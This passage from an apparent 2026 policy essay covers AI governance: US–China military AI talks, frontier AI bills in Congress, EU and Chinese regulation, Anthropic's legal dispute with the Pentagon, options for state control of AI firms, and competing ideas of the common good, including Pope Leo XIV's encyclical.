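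Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement Bessent described is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

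Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. Outsiders could not tell whether an officer had weighed an attack or had merely clicked "approve" on a machine's plan. This makes the promise hard to verify, so it resembles the biological weapons treaty more than the test ban.

These agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again, including for data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His statement suggests that the US government thinks the reward for being first exceeds the shared danger. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in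 mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Three American proposals

The United States still has no law specifically for frontier AI. Eleven AI bills had passed committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier models that members of Congress had in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would allow the government to block dangerous ones.

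| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would regulate AI models much as American law regulates drugs, so it would probably cause some of the same delays. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. For instance, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

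Opinion in Congress on state AI laws has shifted quickly. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have overridden these laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan's support, also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

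All three bills will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. The Democrats won the midterm elections, which should help, but Trump can veto a bill, and he said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to start, so even if it passed early in 2027, it would apply mainly from the second half of 2028. By then, developers a year behind the leaders would probably have surpassed today's best models.

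### Europe's timetable and China's plans

The EU has the most complete AI law in force, which takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

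The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply automatically to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 used about twice that much computation, while training DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher, used less than half the threshold. The Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, but someone has to notice each time it no longer picks out the models it was meant for.

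China already has a form of licensing. Since 2023 companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which pays close attention to political content. A comprehensive AI law has been under discussion for years, but the government dropped it from its legislative plan in 2025. The news site ifeng reported that in November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. China's one-party government can pass such a law faster than Congress can, but it wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and a strict limit on frontier models would make that harder.

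## Who commands AI, the state or the company

People who say the United States leads in AI mean that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. These companies own the frontier models, decide when to train the next ones and set the terms of use for their customers, including the armed forces. Their lead adds to the government's power only if the government can buy, persuade or compel them. If it can't, a few chief executives may make national policy on AI, but if there is no limit on its power over the companies, the president gains the kind of exclusive control that Davidson and his co-authors think could make a coup possible.

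### Who pays for frontier AI and who understands it

The US government paid for much of the early research on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but private money dominates AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the first figure leaves out military research and the second includes much more than research. The boom in data centres since then has probably widened the gap.

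The companies also know more about their models than officials do. In July 2026 government lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The developers cannot fully explain a model's behavior either, but they have its weights, its training records and the people who built it. Government testers can measure what a finished model does, but they depend on the company for most other information.

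### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in November 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. The Pentagon seemed content with these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in a court order of March 2026, which a LessWrong user posted in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

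In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic agreed to everything except the two uses it already prohibited. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

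Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI is too unreliable for them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

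Amodei also called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because the suppliers an army depends on most are also the ones that can do it the most harm.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Meanwhile, according to Segal, Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover.

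The formal letters Anthropic received on 4 March were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers later agreed that military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers. Two days after the letters, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

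### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the first designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, on 26 March. She made her decision permanent on 27 August, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. She found that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. But Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

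The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, two of three appeals judges upheld the second designation. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Amodei had written in February that the company never objected to particular operations, though asking what a contract covers is not quite the same as objecting. The two judges thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

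The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Both are about the risk of sabotage or similar interference, but the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary", which hardly describes an American company that openly states its terms, while the law in the other case refers to "any person".

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,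 predicted that it would agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government. Unless the ruling changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the government cannot enforce the wider bans.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability to voters, who can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Officers who plan an operation around an AI system also need to know that it will work when they need it, and a company that forbids two uses today could forbid more later, for worse reasons. If Americans want to ban autonomous weapons or limit surveillance, Congress can do it. The appeals judges took a similar view, writing that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance of risks (quoted in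 Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

In Anthropic's favor, businesses can normally decline work they think is wrong, and a manufacturer often knows best when its product is unsafe. A promise to use AI only lawfully is also weak protection when the officials who want to use it are the first to interpret the law. A president with bad intentions would face one fewer obstacle if no supplier could refuse.

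These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lin noted that everyone in her case, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to drop Claude. The government loses little by respecting one company's refusal if another will do the work, as OpenAI's quick deal suggests. But if one company were years ahead, its terms of use would in practice become national policy, and the government would have a much stronger reason to override them. Competition between AI companies therefore protects their freedom to refuse work as well as the government's freedom to choose a supplier.

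Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, thinks the dispute should never have depended on a company's conscience. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, she calls for legislation that prohibits mass surveillance and makes governments demand safety tests when they buy AI. Public purchasing is worth about 13 per cent of GDP in OECD countries, so governments have a lot of influence as buyers. The Pentagon used that influence to remove safeguards, which is a good reason not to rely on purchasing without legislation.

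### How completely does the Party direct Chinese companies?

Segal writes that there is little question the Communist Party is in command in China. It sets long-term goals, such as its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and directs state money towards them. Company law requires firms to accommodate Party organisations. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. The policy of military-civil fusion is meant to get civilian technology to the armed forces faster.

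The Party can also punish companies severely. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group two days before it was due, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. The next year they fined its sister company Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Segal regards the stable relationship between companies and the state as one of China's advantages, but these penalties suggest that the relationship may be less stable than that.

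The Party can stop companies from doing something more easily than it can make them do what it wants. Alibaba and ByteDance, for instance, still wanted Nvidia's chips while Beijing was steering them towards Chinese ones. DeepSeek, whose R1 model did the most to change foreign opinions of Chinese AI, grew out of a private hedge fund rather than a state project.

In a field experiment published in 2024, the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese investment firms to rate profiles of possible backers, and used the answers to match the firms with real backers. On average, private firms disliked backers with government ties, and the most successful firms disliked them most. The main reason seems to have been fear of political interference. So the Party's money probably has the least influence over the companies that can most easily raise money elsewhere.

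Military-civil fusion reaches private companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) identified 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, and about three-quarters of them reported no state ownership. These contracts do not show that the Party forced anyone to take part, since American companies also compete for military work. The two countries differ most clearly in what happens after a company refuses. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its cases, whereas a Chinese company that publicly defied the army could hardly expect the courts to protect it.

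### From partnership to nationalisation

Americans who want the state to have more control over frontier AI have proposed several arrangements, which would move power in different directions.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Effect on the concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership through contracts | Access to models on negotiated terms | Power stays divided between the government and several companies |
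| Licensing | A veto over training or release | Officials gain power over every developer, and small ones may drop out |
| Evaluators inside companies | Independent knowledge of models and safety work | Little change, unless someone can act on what they find |
| Public ownership of shares | Part of the profits, and votes if the stake is large enough | Depends on who controls the votes |
| Nationalisation | Command of the models, staff and chips | The executive branch gains nearly all the power |

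Segal favours partnership and warns that politicising the relationship could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American AI. Partnership is the easiest arrangement to reverse, but it leaves the companies in charge of the most dangerous decisions, such as when to train a more capable model.

Licensing would give officials a say in those decisions. The government that blacklisted Anthropic could then also refuse it a licence, and might threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the government be able to block dangerous models, but only through a defined procedure. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, accepts that such decisions will involve disputed judgements. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the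 public's risks against their own benefits.

Evaluators inside the companies would help the state learn more about the models without giving it command of them. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and the White House has encouraged other developers to do something similar. Amodei has compared such monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power, though they could still embarrass the company with a public warning.

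A government can own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel but got no seat on its board. A similar stake in AI companies could give citizens a share of the profits, but it would also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with those companies.

Nationalisation would give the state the most control over AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because he thought private companies could neither keep AGI secrets from China nor safely command something so powerful. The government gained a similar legal monopoly on atomic energy in 1946, and let private companies own reactors, under licence, only after a 1954 law. But it had built the atomic industry itself, whereas it would have to take AI from companies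 that already have hundreds of millions of users.

A president probably could not take over AI companies alone. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Davidson and Hadshar argued in 2024 that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project might be easier to guard against spies and would end the race between American companies. But it would also put the best AI and the armed forces under the same person and leave no rival company to refuse an order.

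### What one company can change by slowing down

Companies can also slow the development and release of AI. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

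*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short partly because Anthropic's other research continues, so in January it can start training with better methods than it had in November.

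The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They also measure only lost time, so a six-week delay that prevented the theft of a model's weights would be worth far more than two or three days.

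Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's caution, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster by competing at the front. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he says his method works less well from behind, which gives a company that believes in it a reason to keep racing.

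*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an article reporting that Anthropic once said a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation needed. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies similarly wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI together.

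Money is another reason for doubt. Karpf complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public share offering. The company went ahead, and Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. That is slightly encouraging for other companies considering a short pause, but it is little evidence of how shareholders would react to one long enough to lose the lead.

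Amodei rejects a complete halt because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues think reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with Beijing. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

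## What it would mean for AI to serve the common good

Whether AI companies should slow down, and how much the state should direct them, depends partly on what AI is meant to achieve. Nearly everyone in these disputes wants AI to serve the common good, but the phrase has at least three meanings, so people who agree on it can still disagree about almost every decision.

### Three meanings of the common good

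The simplest meaning of the common good is total welfare. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham judged laws by how much happiness they produced, counting each person's happiness equally. On this view, a community has no good beyond the good of its members, and a large enough gain for some people can make up for a loss to others.

An older tradition defines the common good by the conditions people share. Aristotle wrote that good governments aim at the common advantage and corrupt ones at the rulers' own. He thought a city existed so that its people could live well, which for citizens included helping to run it. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas made the common good part of his definition of law. The Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council described it in 1965 as the social conditions that let people, alone and in groups, fulfil themselves more completely and easily. Honest courts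 are one such condition, and if a country closed them to a tenth of its people, paying everyone else more would not make up for the loss.

Because free people disagree about what a good life is, liberal philosophers want the state to settle disputes through procedures that everyone can accept as fair, such as elections, courts and equal rights. On a purely procedural view, the common good is whatever those procedures decide. John Rawls, the best-known liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, thought fair procedures were not enough and that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off.

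### An AI system that ends most paid work

Suppose a country consists of 90 workers and 10 business owners. An AI system takes over nearly all the paid work and doubles the country's income. The owners could keep the gains and leave the workers to live on odd jobs, or the government could tax the owners and pay the workers a dividend.

| | Before | AI, no dividend | AI with a dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
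| Income of each worker | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Income of each owner | $150,000 | $1,110,000 | $660,000 |
| National income | $6 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Change in total welfare | – | −180 points | +45 points |

In the last row, welfare is assumed to rise by one point whenever a person's income doubles and fall by one point whenever it halves, so an extra dollar matters more to someone poor. Without the dividend, welfare falls sharply even though national income doubles. The dividend leaves everyone with more money, and welfare rises. But this measure leaves out anything workers lose besides their pay. If losing paid work itself lowered each worker's welfare by more than half a point (equivalent to a pay cut of about 29 per cent), total welfare would fall even with the dividend.

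People in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas care most about what the former workers can still do with their lives. In the early 1930s researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time and the local library had stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half in two years. The villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot show how people would live on $60,000 a year.

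The tradition is divided about work. Aristotle imagined shuttles that wove cloth by themselves and thought that masters would then need no slaves. He considered leisure better than labour, provided people used it well. Pope John Paul II, by contrast, argued in 1981 that people develop themselves through work. On that view, a dividend could not fully replace it. Some evidence supports Aristotle. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they had no more to do than before. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what others expect, and it might shrink if hardly anyone had a job.

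A liberal would also ask who made the decision. If ministers and an AI company agreed on the system and the dividend in private, everyone's income would be the same as if voters had chosen both, but voters would have had no say. If voters chose to pay no dividend, a pure proceduralist would have to accept that result, whereas Rawls would reject it because the worst off would lose.

The procedures might not survive automation either. Kulveit and colleagues warned that citizens who live on state payments lose leverage over the state, so after a fair vote to automate everything, later votes could matter little. At a minimum, a procedural view must bar voters from making decisions that later voters can't reverse.

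### Pope Leo's encyclical

The most prominent recent statement about AI and the common good is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), a formal letter of papal teaching published on 25 May 2026. It presents AI as a new industrial revolution and warns that it could widen inequality and weaken democracy, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). Leo XIII responded to the earlier industrial revolution in 1891 with an encyclical defending workers' right to organise and to earn enough to live on. The present pope has said he chose his name partly because of that encyclical.

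Leo denies that technology is neutral. "Every technical tool embodies choices and priorities," he writes in a passage quoted by the Catholic magazine Commonweal. He finds those choices in what a tool measures, ignores and optimises, and in how it classifies people. For example, software that ranks job applicants by their years of unbroken employment puts people who took time off to raise children lower on the list, even if the employer has no wish to exclude them. Leo therefore thinks it is not enough to ask whether someone uses a system for good or bad purposes. His position is close to Winner's view that designers can settle who gains from a machine before anyone uses it.

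German radio is an awkward case for the claim that technology is *never* neutral, since the same transmitters first slowed the Nazis and then helped them. Leo could rightly answer that radio still favoured whoever controlled it. But "never neutral" can then mean anything from a slight bias to a design that determines the outcome, and a regulator would need to know which applies.

Leo also calls for people to "disarm" AI, which Religion News Service summarises as freeing it from military and economic interests. This goes further than banning autonomous weapons. He asks states to regulate AI companies more strictly and to agree on international rules, and he wants ordinary people and communities to help decide how the technology develops. Developers would have to accept outside limits on what they build and sell.

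Literally freeing AI from economic interests would require another source of funding, because private investors fund nearly all frontier models. The demand for regulation suggests a more modest aim, in which companies still make money from AI but investors and generals no longer decide by themselves what it is for.

### How people answered the pope

Leo invited Anthropic, an AI company, to reply at the launch. Its co-founder Chris Olah told the audience that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, the wish to stay at the frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). This was an unusual admission from a company that investors valued at $965 billion in 2026. Olah concluded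 that AI needs informed critics whom those incentives cannot influence. But such critics can only persuade, because he did not propose giving them any power to stop a laboratory.

Olah thinks AI may displace human labour on a very large scale, while a handful of wealthy nations do most of the development. A rich country could tax its AI companies to support its own displaced workers, but nobody has a comparable way to share the gains with workers in Bangladesh or Kenya. "We do not have a mechanism for this," he said. In the example of the 100 people, most of the workers would live in a country whose government cannot tax the owners.

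The encyclical has found support in the technology industry. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it by late August, according to McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*. Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, argues that many people at the AI laboratories share the Church's view of humanity, although transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human limits, has some support there. Endorsements are easy to give, though, and don't show which rules these people would accept.

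Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, criticised a "technocratic paradigm", roughly the habit of treating nature and people as things to control. Commonweal found this idea too broad to be of much use in public debate. It praises Leo for making the idea easier to use by showing more exactly where to look for the danger and how to challenge it.

Critics on the left complain that Leo does not identify who could force companies to change. Francis tried to strengthen unions and popular movements, and Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) finds Leo less clear about who can mobilise against corporate power. Leo's own means are also limited. *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), an essay in the magazine Public Books, points out that the encyclical makes no claim to infallibility and that Leo relied on "words and words alone".

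### Who gets the gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the gains from new technology reach most people only when workers and citizens have countervailing power, meaning enough strength to bargain with its owners. They reject the assumption that higher productivity eventually raises everyone's wages.

Their reasoning depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a day. The owner installs machines that let two people make 150. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 75, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Wages rise with productivity if a technology also creates new jobs that need people, or if workers can insist on a share of the gains.

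British history seems at first to fit this. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change to new kinds of work, such as on the railways, and to workers' growing political strength.

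But wages began to catch up well before most working men could vote. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and that wages rose once owners had reinvested enough of their profits. If he is right, bargaining power may have mattered less than Acemoglu and Johnson think.

AI creates a harder problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's theory, because workers have little countervailing power once employers no longer need them. The two economists want governments to steer companies early towards tools that help workers, partly by ending tax rules that favour machines over people. That makes sense while most people still have jobs, but if it fails, people have nothing to replace their bargaining power.

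The investor Marc Andreessen thinks markets already spread the gains from technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. Andreessen also argues that slowing AI would cause deaths from diseases it could have helped cure. This is his best argument, since the victims of delay are real even though nobody can name them, and people seldom blame a regulator who delays a useful drug.

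His optimism also has some historical support. By the World Bank's older measure, the share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from about 38 per cent in 1990 to about 9 per cent in 2019, largely because of economic growth. Much of the fall happened in China, where the state opened markets but kept a large role in the economy.

The 2 per cent is an average from an economy where rivals could copy inventions and most adults could earn a wage. Competition pushes prices down only if competitors can keep up, so a company with a lead that nobody could close might keep far more than 2 per cent. Lower prices also help people less if they have lost their income. In the example, workers on $10,000 would be as well off as before only if prices fell by 80 per cent. AI might cut the price of legal advice or software that much, but hardly the price of city land. Andreessen would reply that new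 jobs have always appeared. That is true so far, but whether they appear again depends on whether there is still paid work that people can do better or more cheaply than AI.

### Service to the nation

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, both executives at the software company Palantir, make a different complaint about markets. They argue that Silicon Valley owes its existence to government money and military projects, but that its best engineers went on to build shopping sites and photo-sharing apps. They think those engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible, including by building AI weapons.

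The argument has force because national defence protects everyone, including those who refuse to contribute. If every talented engineer in a democracy left the work to someone else, the country could lose to a dictatorship whose engineers cannot refuse. Karp and Zamiska also think that a country needs shared beliefs and projects as well as fair procedures to hold together, which puts them closer to Aristotle than to most modern liberals.

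Governments supplied about 55 per cent of Palantir's revenue in 2024, so Karp and Zamiska profit from the duty they describe, though that alone does not make them wrong. A deeper problem is that an engineer cannot serve "the nation" directly, only a particular government with particular orders. In April 2025 the US immigration authorities gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software to help find people to deport. Americans disagree about whether this serves or harms the nation. Karp and Zamiska can answer that elected officials should decide, but then their argument rests on the fair procedures they find insufficient. That answer also gives an engineer no guidance when officials begin to undermine those procedures.

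### A nation's good and humanity's

Definitions of the common good also differ in whose good they include. Bentham counted everyone's happiness, so he would have had no reason to exclude foreigners. Pope John XXIII wrote in 1963 that individual states could no longer secure the good of all humanity, and he called for a worldwide authority, created by consent rather than force. But a country's elections usually exclude foreigners. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, but only they elect the government that decided in June 2026 who could use Anthropic's best models.

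A country can often pursue its own good without harming others. Conflict becomes severe when its leaders think it can be safe only by dominating its rivals. Two countries can both be safe if each can survive an attack, but if Washington and Beijing each consider dominance necessary, at most one can have what it wants. Their fear alone may start a race that leaves both worse off.

There is a serious case for putting the nation first anyway. A government has special duties to the people who elected it and pay for it, much as parents do to their children. If some country is going to dominate, people elsewhere might also be safer under a democracy than under a dictatorship. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would share AI's benefits with the countries that support it.

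The weak point is the promise to share. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, foreigners would know that the handouts could stop, and they could not vote against the government that paid them. To make its promise credible, the country would have to give them some power to enforce it, and would then no longer dominate them completely.

Peter Thiel, who founded Palantir with Karp and others, used the national-interest argument against the encyclical. At the Aspen Ideas Festival this summer, he accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). In September he called the pope a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that the party "is not going to listen to the pope" (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*). By that reasoning, the encyclical could slow only the United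 States and its allies, because Americans might listen.

Thiel is probably right that the pope has more influence in Washington than in Beijing. A moral appeal that only one side hears can shift power to the other. George Orwell made a similar charge in 1942, when he called pacifism "objectively pro-Fascist". Two years later he criticised this way of arguing, including his own use of it, because it ignores people's motives.

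More importantly, Thiel's argument overlooks that Leo asks for international rules as well as national ones. China might accept limits that also bind the United States, for reasons that have nothing to do with the Church. Thiel's objection is therefore an argument against burdensome American limits that China does not match. It hardly applies to a joint agreement, or to rules that would make sense for the United States even alone, such as better protection of model weights against theft.

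### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that Americans want both AI safety and a national lead in AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. About the same share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Politicians can cite these results to support either regulation or a race with other countries, but the results do not show which aim people would give up if they had to choose.

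The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of American AI experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts know more about the technology, but they also earn their living from it, and many people outside the field may have better reason to worry about their jobs. By September 2026, the public's mood had become enough of a problem for the industry that Thiel spoke about an American backlash.

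Opinion of AI varies greatly between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Fast economic growth may have given people in Asia better experiences with new technology. Ipsos also surveys people online, so its respondents in China and Indonesia are mostly city dwellers who are richer and better educated than average, and people in China may be careful about criticising something their government promotes.

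How much these answers matter depends on what the common good means. Someone who wants to maximise welfare can use them as rough evidence of what makes people happy or anxious. For a proceduralist, a poll is a poor substitute for a vote after public debate, although it can show that officials are ignoring almost everyone.

Public approval cannot settle what is good. In March 1942 pollsters found that 93 per cent of Americans supported moving Japanese immigrants away from the Pacific coast, and 59 per cent supported moving American citizens of Japanese descent. The government sent both groups to camps. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid $20,000 to each survivor.
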